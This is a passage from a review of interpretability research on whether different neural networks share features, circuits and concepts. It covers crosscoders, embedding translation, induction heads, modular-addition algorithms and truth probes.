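Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five crosscoders with different seeds or different sizes of the exclusive part. The latent for Communist Party positions appeared in all five, and the one for American exceptionalism appeared in four. They also found a latent for Communist Party positions when they compared GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but this only partly replicates the result because the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3. In the same comparison, they found a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it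 made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

These results don't estimate how much two models differ, because the researchers chose the 5% shares before training. A crosscoder trained on two identical copies of Llama would still have 6,554 supposedly exclusive latents for each copy. Most of the latents in the exclusive parts didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

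SharedSAE's design has the opposite bias because every latent starts out as shared. Ognev and colleagues examined 66 latents that seemed to belong to one model, using the encoders' raw scores without selecting the highest ones. Only 24 of them, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in a single model. One method assigns 10% of its latents to single models and the other almost none, mainly because their designs differ.

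### Translating embeddings without matching texts

All the maps so far rely on running both models on the same text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that removes this requirement. It translates embeddings, the lists of numbers that embedding models produce for whole texts. It has an adapter for each model and a shared translator that brings these embeddings into a common space. It learns from two collections of embeddings without information about which ones correspond.

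Because the method has no pairs to learn from, it has to use the overall shape of the two collections. This is like lining up two maps of the same country that have no place names or compass. Turning one map until its towns line up with those on the other works if the pattern of towns is irregular enough and both maps show roughly the same towns.

In one test, Jha and colleagues translated embeddings into the space of a model called GTR and looked for the correct match among 8,192 texts:

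| Method | Average cosine with the correct embedding | Correct match ranked first | Average rank of the correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |

Optimal transport, an older method, fits one cloud of points onto another while moving the points as little as possible overall. It achieved a cosine of 0.70 but almost never found the right text, so a high cosine alone is poor evidence of a good translation. This may be because embeddings of unrelated texts also have much in common. The ranks are better evidence, because vec2vec could do well on them only by distinguishing one text from thousands of others.

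The translator is flexible, but this matters less than usual because it was trained without the correct pairings. A flexible map could match the two overall shapes and still pair the wrong texts, so finding the right pairs means that the shapes share a lot of detail. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same kind of alignment.

However, developers train all these models to place texts with similar meanings close together, often by contrastive learning, the method that Huh and colleagues assumed in their idealised derivation. The texts for both models in this test also came from the same collection of questions and answers, which made the overall shapes easier to match. The result is good evidence that embedding models organise texts in similar ways, but it doesn't show that language models share features in their intermediate layers.

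### A common interface and the models that don't fit it

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a common space for those intermediate layers. Each model has its own linear adapter into a 3,072-dimensional space and another out of it, and all the models share two small nonlinear networks. They trained the system on matched texts from versions of Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon. They then froze the system and attached OLMo-2-7B by training only its two adapters.

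Tools built for the original four models worked on OLMo without adjustment. Linear classifiers for nine properties, including refusal and toxicity, averaged 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An SAE trained in the common space activated 32 latents at a time, and about 24 of them were the same for OLMo as for the other models.

Kim and colleagues also translated an activation from one model, substituted it for the corresponding activation in another, and let the receiving model's upper layers predict the next token. The prediction matched the receiving model's usual one 72–88% of the time, while the two original models' predictions matched only 59–67% of the time. This shows that the upper layers can use the translated activation. But the researchers replaced the activation only at the last token, so the receiving model still had its own activations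 for the earlier tokens.

These results apply to a selected group of models. Before building the system, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between Llama-3.2-3B and each of nine candidates, then tested how often the mapped activation identified the right text among 4,096. It did so at least 98.6% of the time for four candidates. It did so at most 4.7% of the time for the other five, versions of Phi, Gemma, Mistral, Yi and Apertus, and the team excluded them. The ten models they attached later all belonged to the same four families as the original models.

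The screening is better evidence about the universality hypothesis than the finished system is, because it used a more rigid map and included the failures. Taken at face value, more than half of the candidates lack a simple linear correspondence with Llama. Even the successful maps explained only 35–44% of the variance in activations, so identifying the right text doesn't require the representations to agree closely.

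The failures may partly reflect how the team fitted the maps. The linear map from Llama to Apertus explained 30% of the variance, but the map from Apertus to Llama did much worse than always predicting the average. A few extreme activations in Apertus could have thrown off those predictions. Ognev and colleagues used more data and tuned settings, and their linear maps explained 61% of the variance on average between four models, including a smaller Gemma. They also used a much later layer, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Repeating the screening at several depths, with settings tuned for each pair, would help show whether the models really differ or the fitting procedure failed to connect them.

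## Whether different networks learn the same circuits and algorithms

Two models could have the same features but compute with them differently, so evidence about features doesn't settle whether circuits are universal. Researchers have compared circuits less often than features, partly because they have worked out so few circuits in full. In language models, the best-known candidate for a universal circuit is the induction head.

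### Completing a repeated pair

Attention heads are the parts of a Transformer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives weights to the earlier tokens and copies information mainly from those with the most weight. Induction heads use this to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Suppose a model reads "Vera Lund waved. Vera" and has to predict the next word. Even if the name never occurred in its training data, it can predict "Lund" by using two heads in different layers:

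1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Lund" now also holds the information that "Vera" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Vera", with this added information. It finds a match at "Lund", puts most of its weight there, and makes "Lund" more likely as the next token.

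*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34 Transformers during training. It defined induction heads by their behaviour when a model reads a sequence of random tokens twice. On the second pass, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time, and makes that token more likely. Because the tokens are random, a head can't pass this test by memorising common pairs.

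Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed during a short period early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, which is called in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

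Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size, though their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. The circuit could be universal even if that claim is wrong. For universality, it matters more that they traced the mechanism in detail only in small models. In large ones, they identified induction heads by the random-token test, which a head could pass without relying on a previous-token head.

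Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit in Mamba-130M, one of the two models whose features they had compared. Mamba has no attention heads. In each layer, a local convolution mixes the last few tokens before they enter the state, Mamba's running summary of the text. The researchers used path patching, which replaces chosen activations with the activations from a run on altered text. If the altered text has "Vera Holm" instead of "Vera Lund", the replacements that most reduce the model's score for "Lund" show where it stores the name.

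The state in layer 17 of 24 had by far the largest effect. The information entered this state one token late, at the word after "Lund", where the convolution combined "Vera" and "Lund". So Mamba also stores a token together with the one before it and retrieves the pair later, but it uses different parts and has a delay that Transformers don't have. Wang and colleagues don't know why the delay occurs. They describe the two circuits as the same algorithm but haven't measured how similar they are.

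This is stronger evidence for universality than another Transformer would provide, because the shared procedure can't come from attention heads. But the task has few possible solutions, so it is an easier test of universality than a task with many. A model could find the earlier "Vera" and then move one position forward, but any method has to connect "Lund" with "Vera".

### The same steps in different heads

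Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one of their four tasks, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John". Other researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 does this. In Pythia, the circuit has three steps:

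1. Induction heads, along with duplicate-token heads in most of the models, detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads pass this on, so that later heads avoid the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely.

To test whether a model still used these steps, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads responsible for one step and measured how much the answer changed. They divided this change by the change from disabling everything that could feed into the next step. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads in the last step. Once the circuit had formed, the ratio stayed stable in every model they tested with at least 160 million parameters.

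The heads that carried out the steps changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. A list of the heads would therefore describe only one stage in the training of one model, while the three steps describe all the later stages.

Even the steps differed somewhat between models. Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads, but the larger models did. Copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models but hurt GPT-2's performance by lowering the score of the correct name. The Pythia models also share an architecture and training set-up, so most of the evidence comes from models that would be expected to be similar. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

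### One method on different circles

Researchers can check more directly whether two networks use the same algorithm if the networks are small enough to analyse completely. A common task for such networks is modular addition, which is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. If *p* is 7, 3 + 5 gives 1, because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small Transformer did this by placing the numbers on circles. A circle of frequency *k* has the number *a* at an angle of 2π*ka*/*p*. When *p* is 7, this means moving *ka* steps around a circle with seven positions:

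| Position on the circle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number at frequency 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Number at frequency 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

To add two numbers, the network adds their angles and reads off the number at the resulting position. At frequency 1, the numbers 3 and 5 are at positions 3 and 5. The positions add up to 8, which is one full turn plus 1, and position 1 holds the number 1. At frequency 3, the same numbers are at positions 2 and 1. These positions add up to 3, and position 3 also holds the number 1. The method works for every pair because 3*a* + 3*b* = 3(*a* + *b*).

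The algorithm is the same in both cases, but the features are different. At frequency 1, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 6. At frequency 3, they are 2 and 5. Every other number also has different neighbours on the two circles, so the neighbour score for the two nearest numbers is 0, whereas unrelated arrangements would average a third. CKA is also 0, RSA is −0.5, and no linear map can predict a number's place on one circle from its place on the other. By all these measures, a network using one circle would seem to have nothing in common with a network using the other. Multiplying every label on the first circle by 5 makes the two match perfectly, but a researcher would have to understand the algorithm to think of doing so.

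Real networks usually combine several frequencies, which makes the correct answer stand out more. Suppose a network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the sum. With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and the highest wrong score is 0.62. Adding the scores from frequency 3 raises the correct answer's score to 2 and lowers the highest wrong score to 0.40.

### From addition to other groups

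Chughtai and colleagues extended this method to groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the set, in which every member has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to 6 form a group under addition modulo 7. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form another, called S₅, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

The general method gives each member *a* a matrix *ρ*(*a*), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation, which is a different use of the word from the one in machine learning. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different set. The algorithm has three steps:

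1. Convert the inputs *a* and *b* into *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*).
2. Multiply the matrices to get *ρ*(*ab*).
3. Score each possible answer *c* by the trace of *ρ*(*ab*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹), meaning the sum of the entries on its diagonal. If *c* is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace.

In one network trained on S₅, Chughtai and colleagues found two sets of matrices. The "sign" set uses 1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. The "standard" set consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Together, the two sets explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. Removing the standard matrices for *ab* from the neurons' activations raised the loss from near zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

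The team then examined networks with and without attention on seven groups, using four seeds for each. All fitted the algorithm, but they used different sets of matrices. When the team trained 50 networks on S₅ that differed only in their seeds, most used two sets, typically sign and standard, but others used different sets or more than two. These sets are the features in this task, so Chughtai and colleagues regard the result as evidence against strong universality.

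Simplicity and performance only partly explain which sets of matrices the networks learned. The networks consistently learned the sign set first and never learned the set of 6 × 6 matrices. But they learned the standard set more often than another set of 4 × 4 matrices that gives better performance for the same total weight size.

### A different reading of the same task

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) also analysed networks trained on S₅, and found what they call a coset circuit. A coset is a certain kind of subset of a group, such as all the rearrangements that move the first card to third place. If *a* belongs to this coset and *b* moves the card in third place to fifth, then doing *a* and then *b* moves the first card to fifth place. A network that keeps track of enough facts like this can identify the combined rearrangement without explicitly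 multiplying matrices.

Stander and colleagues tested their account with causal experiments. According to a later study of modular addition, they trained their networks under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues, and their result refuted the claim that all such networks use the matrix algorithm.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart from activation patterns alone because their mathematics overlaps. A rearrangement of five cards can be written as a 5 × 5 table, with a 1 in row 1 and column 3 if the first card moves to third place. Each entry then records whether the rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. Apart from a constant part, the table contains the same information as the standard matrix, so a neuron that tracks this kind of coset will also look like part of the standard set. To distinguish the accounts, researchers have to test what operation the neurons carry out,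 not only what information they contain. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied in most detail had just 128 hidden neurons, so a dispute over its algorithm is a reason for caution when comparing much larger models.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also use the same circles in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and found two algorithms.

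The Clock algorithm adds the angles *u* and *v* of two numbers by multiplying their coordinates, using identities such as cos(*u* + *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* − sin *u* sin *v*. Attention can do the multiplication. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. This needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

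The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the score of an answer *c* show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is 2π*k*/*p*. The extra factor in the Pizza formula approaches zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. Using several circles with different frequencies reduces this problem. When *p* is 7, for example, the factor for 2 and 5 is only 0.22 at frequency 1 but 0.62 at frequency 3.

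Zhong and colleagues compared a standard Transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores from each circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. This network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three. The standard Transformer's outputs fitted the Clock algorithm, and three circles were enough for it to get every sum right.

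They then varied the strength of the learned attention between these extremes. Networks tended to learn the Clock algorithm when attention was strong and the Pizza algorithm when it was weak. The boundary between the two was fairly sharp and moved as networks became wider. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer Transformers placed the numbers on circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves, which the researchers left for future work.

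### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that the Clock and Pizza circuits are two versions of one abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to reconstruct a number from its remainders. For example, to add 4 and 7 modulo 15, one can use remainders after division by 3 and by 5. The sum leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3, so it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. It leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, so it must be 1, 6 or 11. The answer is 11, the only number in both lists.

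These lists are cosets. A prime modulus such as 7 or 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets as numbers close together on a circle of a given frequency. For the earlier sum, 3 + 5 = 1 (mod 7), a cosine wave of frequency 1 that peaks at 1 is positive for 0, 1 and 2. A wave of frequency 3 that also peaks at 1 is positive for 1, 3 and 6. Only the correct answer, 1, is in both lists.

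The researchers tested this account on Clock and Pizza Transformers and on networks without attention. In the first layer, nearly all neurons followed cosine waves of this kind. In most settings, replacing the neurons with fitted waves didn't reduce accuracy, although the later layers of Transformers also needed more complex waves. The theory also predicts that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate right from wrong answers clearly, and the number that networks learned did grow logarithmically. One exception is a one-layer network with no trainable embedding of its inputs, which learns every possible frequency. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding prevents this, but McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

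They suggest that their account also covers the circuits Stander and colleagues found for rearrangements, since ordinary cosets are a special case of approximate ones. But their own experiments covered only modular addition, and they present the extension to all groups as a conjecture.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar unification in geometric terms. If two numbers are each represented as an angle on a circle, the pair of angles specifies a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The sum of the angles is a single angle, which specifies a point on a circle. The hypothesis is that networks with different architectures all approximate the same map from the torus to the circle but use different intermediate representations.

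These unifying accounts can be correct even though the Clock and Pizza algorithms differ. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle are especially hard to add only for a network that uses midpoints, so predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it uses them. The account based on approximate cosets predicts how neurons behave and how many frequencies a network will learn. A network that had memorised every sum would not be expected to fit either prediction. The shared map from torus to circle rules out less, because any network that places its inputs on circles and adds correctly has to compute it.

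### Comparing numbers in different model families

Large language models can also solve a simple task in different ways. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* studied how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. Models in the Qwen family used very similar circuits at different sizes, in which a small group of attention heads wrote the relevant information. In other families, this information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

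This is evidence against strong universality for circuits if models from different families count as trained in similar ways. Models in one family usually share a developer and much of their design and data, so the comparison does not show which of these made the Qwen circuits alike. It also suggests that the stability Tigges and colleagues found within Pythia might not extend to other families, even for a simple task.

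### Shared circuits or general-purpose parts

Researchers often judge whether two circuits are alike by counting the components they share. For example, Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the attention heads GPT-2 Medium used to identify a name also belonged to its circuit for a task about coloured objects. They took this as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. But some components might appear in the circuit for any task because the model can't work without them.

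Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The tasks included addition, logic, identifying a name and answering science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated every component's effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that contain its neurons) as the components, and once with individual neurons.

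| | Whole components | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components were therefore consistent from example to example but hardly specific to a task. On average, removing another task's circuit damaged a task about as much as removing its own did. Addition was an exception in a further test, where removing the components in its circuit that were not in another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task, but few neurons recurred across examples of the same task. SAE latents from one of the models gave similar results.

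In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. In every task, one of these heads put most of its weight on the start of the text, and the other two focused on relevant tokens. These look like general-purpose parts. The 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found counted only attention heads, so shared MLP blocks can't explain it, but general-purpose heads might.

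The circuits researchers find also depend on their method, and in Li and Subramani's tests, changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average when found with a single method, while circuits for the same task shared 23% when found with two different methods.

Li and Subramani compared tasks within each model, not circuits between models, but their results suggest a control for comparing models. If two models appear to share a circuit for addition, the match should be closer than the match between one model's circuit for addition and the other's circuit for logic. The same control would help with the vision circuits that Thasarathan and colleagues compared, since two models may keep some of the same features for every class, not just for rabbits. Overlap that isn't specific to a task is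 less of a problem for the three steps that Tigges and colleagues found than for their comparisons of which components belonged to a circuit, because for the steps they tested what each type of head did and how it affected the next step.

### How the level of description decides the answer

Suppose one network adds modulo 7 with the Clock algorithm and circles of frequencies 1 and 2, while another uses the Pizza algorithm and frequencies 1 and 3. Whether they have "the same circuit" depends on how closely one looks:

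| Level of description | First network | Second network | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Correct sums | Correct sums | Yes |
| Abstract algorithm | Approximate cosets | Approximate cosets | Yes |
| Operations | Multiplies coordinates | Finds midpoints and takes absolute values | No |
| Features | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1 and 3 | One of two |

Networks that solve the same task always match under a general enough description, because their inputs and outputs are the same. Saying that they share an algorithm is informative only if it rules out other ways of getting the same answers. The account of induction heads does this by specifying that the model stores each token with the one before it. Saying that "both models compare the numbers correctly" doesn't rule out other methods, and the Qwen models and their competitors do differ in where the relevant information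 appears.

The lower rows of the table test strong universality, and the results from small networks are mostly evidence against it. The evidence that networks share an abstract algorithm is better, but it is compatible with weak universality.

The level that matters depends on what a researcher wants to reuse. An edit that disables one head transfers to a new model only if that model has a head with the same role. The abstract algorithm is enough for a researcher who only wants to know what to look for. Tigges and colleagues knew from GPT-2 which kinds of heads to expect in Pythia, but they still had to find those heads in each model.

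## Whether models agree on abstract concepts and on reasoning

Researchers often look for agreement on reasoning and on abstract concepts such as truth and honesty in the later layers of two models, but a single layer can represent both concrete and abstract properties. A middle layer of a language model, for example, may have one direction for the letter *q* and another for whether a statement is true. Two models could score high on similarity at that layer because they represent spelling and topic similarly, even if they represent truth in unrelated ways. To find out whether agreement falls with abstraction, researchers have to compare concrete and abstract properties at the same depth.

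*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) used RSA to compare how people and language models arrange words, then controlled for how concrete each word is. Much of the agreement depended on concreteness. People and models may both separate words like "hammer" from words like "justice" without agreeing on how justice relates to mercy. The study didn't compare language models with one another, but two models could get a high RSA score in the same way.

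### Near and distant sentences

Wu and Khosla compared 16 open models on sentences that differ in controlled ways. The models range from BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For each sentence, they averaged each model's second-to-last-layer activations over all tokens.

Their first method, neighbourhood-weighted RSA, measures agreement at different scales. It keeps the ranks from ordinary RSA but counts a pair of sentences, such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", only if one is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in at least one of the models. This excludes pairs that are far apart in both models, such as a sentence about a bicycle and one about tax law. As *k* grows, more pairs count and the score approaches ordinary RSA.

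On 10,000 sentences from the web, the score was about 0.10 when *k* was 50, 0.31 when *k* was 2,000, and 0.53 for all pairs. The models agreed on which sentences were broadly alike but much less on the order of distances between close ones.

The size of this gap is uncertain, because selecting pairs in this way lowers the score. If two models are unrelated, a pair that is close in one is usually far apart in the other, so the selected pairs have a negative correlation. For small *k* and evenly spread ranks, it comes to about −0.6, which means that 0.10 is well above chance. Wu and Khosla also tried a gradual weighting,

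weight = exp(−(*D*_A + *D*_B) / 2τ)

where *D*_A and *D*_B are the pair's distances in the two models and a smaller τ puts more emphasis on close pairs. Unrelated models score about 0 with these weights, and the real models still agreed less at small scales. Weaker local agreement is therefore probably real, even if the drop from 0.53 to 0.10 exaggerates it.

Gröger and colleagues measured how agreement between language and vision models changed with ability. After calibration, agreement on neighbours kept rising while overall agreement mostly didn't. This is compatible with Wu and Khosla's result, which came from comparing local and overall agreement within pairs of language models. Both results would hold if, for example, a better model raised local agreement from 0.05 to 0.10 and left overall agreement at 0.53.

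### Changing what a sentence means

Wu and Khosla also used a language model to write sets of 50 sentences that share one property, with 150 sets for each property. They computed ordinary RSA within each set and compared it with RSA across the "anchor" sentences from which the sets started:

| What the sentences share | What varies | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| The task or correct response | Phrasing | 0.52 |
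| Meaning | Wording and grammar | 0.50 |
| Nothing in particular (anchor sentences) | Everything | 0.48 |
| The surrounding context | What each sentence says | 0.46 |
| The relation described | The people and things involved | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form | Words and meaning | 0.33 |

The sentences in a set of paraphrases all have the same meaning, so the 0.50 measures agreement about differences in wording and grammar, not meaning. Sentences with a fixed grammatical form differ mainly in meaning, and the models agree least about those. Models may therefore agree less when the differences are mainly in meaning, although fixing the form also removes easy differences, such as whether a sentence is a question or a statement.

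The second method, counterfactual RSA, tests which parts of a sentence the agreement depends on. It gives one model the original sentences and changes some of the other model's input:

counterfactual RSA = ρ(*D*_A(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), *D*_B(*x*ᵢ, *g*(*x*ⱼ)))

This is ordinary RSA except that *g* changes a sentence, for example from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle". For another sentence in the collection, such as "A man is cooking", we compare its distance from the "nobody" version in model A with its distance from the "person" version in model B. The score barely changes if B represents the two versions in nearly the same way, but falls if the change moves the sentence relative to the others.

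Changing logical scope reduced RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom, rearranging clauses or reversing the order of two events had almost no effect. "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president" were nearly interchangeable by this measure.

Changing logical scope may have had a stronger effect than swapping roles partly because it adds or removes a word like "nobody", while swapping the president and the doctor keeps every word. Wu and Khosla argue that this doesn't fully explain the effect of logical scope, which was smallest in the first layer and grew through the middle of the network. That growth suggests that later layers do more with negation than register a word, but not that the models draw the same conclusions from it. The weak effect of swapping roles doesn't show that models ignore roles, since averaging over all tokens could dilute that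 information.

Meaning still affects the overall score. Paraphrasing the sentences given to one model lowered RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, while shuffling their words lowered it to 0.22. In the first layer, shuffled sentences matched nearly as well as intact ones, so the difference develops in later layers. But RSA was still 0.31 when both models read lists of invented words, so a substantial part of the agreement on ordinary sentences may not depend on meaning.

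### Problems that models solve and problems they fail

Two models could represent a question the same way and still reason about it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 16 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each problem, they recorded each model's activations at the last token before its answer.

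Their main analysis covers the 14 smaller models. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The neighbour score was also higher on the problems that fewer models solved, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. The gap in CKA was similar when they included two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models become alike by representing reality correctly, because they would then be most alike on the problems they solve.

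However, the pattern depends on the subject. It was clear for science and misconceptions, but the gap was only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, while a science question allows several lines of reasoning. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results and acknowledge that it needs a separate test.

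They also propose a mechanism. In the six models they examined, attention was spread more evenly over the text on harder problems, which could blend the tokens in much the same way in every model. They measured this spread by entropy, whose maximum is the logarithm of the number of tokens, so longer problems can score higher even if they are no harder for the model. Comparing hard and easy problems of equal length would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

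Usama and Chang then split each model's layers at the first layer where a linear classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models take in a problem similarly but produce the answer differently, and that findings about reasoning in later layers are unlikely to transfer from one model to another.

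That conclusion is too strong. The classifier shows where information about likely success becomes available, which may not be where the model settles on an answer. Another comparison in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, and the paper doesn't explain how this fits with the figure of 0.274. The activations also come from the last token of the problem, so they don't cover any reasoning that a model writes afterwards.

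A third experiment tested whether models share information about their own success. A classifier trained on one model predicted another model's success with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The models have different widths, but Usama and Chang describe no map between them, so it is unclear how they applied one model's classifier to another. Removing the directions that predicted success changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a test with more problems. Usama and Chang take this as evidence that models share the information without using it. But a direction that predicts success may just track how hard a question looks. Removing it needn't change an answer the model stores elsewhere, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether two models reach their answers in the same way.

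### What untrained networks have in common

Usama and Chang's most surprising result is that networks with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. The neighbour score also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435. They infer that the similarity comes from the architecture and that training reduces it.

In two networks with independent random weights, about three of each problem's five nearest neighbours among 800 problems were the same, even though neither network had learned anything about language. The problems themselves must supply this shared structure, because the architecture alone can't produce it. An untrained attention head usually spreads its weight almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token is roughly a random transformation of the average of the words. Two problems that both contain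 "how many apples" will therefore be close together in any such network.

Untrained networks may therefore resemble each other because they preserve the overlap between their inputs. Usama and Chang cite earlier research showing that input statistics can inflate similarity scores, but they don't report any scores corrected for this effect. Khaous and Wisniewski also found, in speech models, that training does not always lower similarity scores.

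A fall from 0.864 to 0.612 could also occur even if models learn a lot in common. Suppose the tables of similarities in two trained models have three unrelated parts. Overlap between inputs accounts for 20% of each table's squared size, structure that both models learned for 41%, and structure unique to that model for 39%. CKA would then be 0.61, with two-thirds of it coming from shared learning. The untrained networks could still score higher because they have little structure besides the overlap. To measure how much models learn in common, researchers would have to remove the part due to the inputs' wording from the tables of both trained and untrained networks, then compare what remains.

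### Whether each model has a truth direction

Studies of a single concept avoid some of these problems. Researchers typically train a linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish true from false statements using a model's activations. If the probe works on new statements, the model has a direction in its activations that tracks truth or something closely related to it. Finding such a direction in each of ten models doesn't show that the directions correspond, since one probe might rely on how familiar a statement is and another on how cautiously it is worded.

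Researchers can show that directions for a concept in two models correspond by mapping the direction from one model to the other, using a map fitted without labels for that concept. They can also check whether the two directions have the same relations to a long list of other things.

There is fairly good evidence that language models can contain a truth direction, a direction in their activations that separates true statements from false ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained on two Llama-2 models, using statements about cities, such as where a city is, and their negations. On negated statements about Spanish translations, the probes were right 96% and 99% of the time, while a classifier that used only the wording was at chance. Two other transfers gave a different pattern. The results show a truth direction in each of two models from one family,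 but the paper did not test whether the two directions correspond.

A model may have more than one such direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on seven datasets and found that the probes' directions were largely perpendicular, so a probe for one task often failed on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes for five types of truth worked on one another's data, but probes trained on sycophantic lies did not work on those five types. Training on all the domains together still produced a direction that worked well on each of them.

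*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports something similar for eight models. Each represented whether an answer was correct, but a probe usually had to be trained on several datasets to work well on new ones. For Mistral-7B, adding datasets improved transfer by 33 to 42 percentage points. Perpendicular probes therefore don't rule out a more general truth direction. Still, researchers comparing two models need to check that they are comparing the same kind of truth.

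### Carrying truth between models

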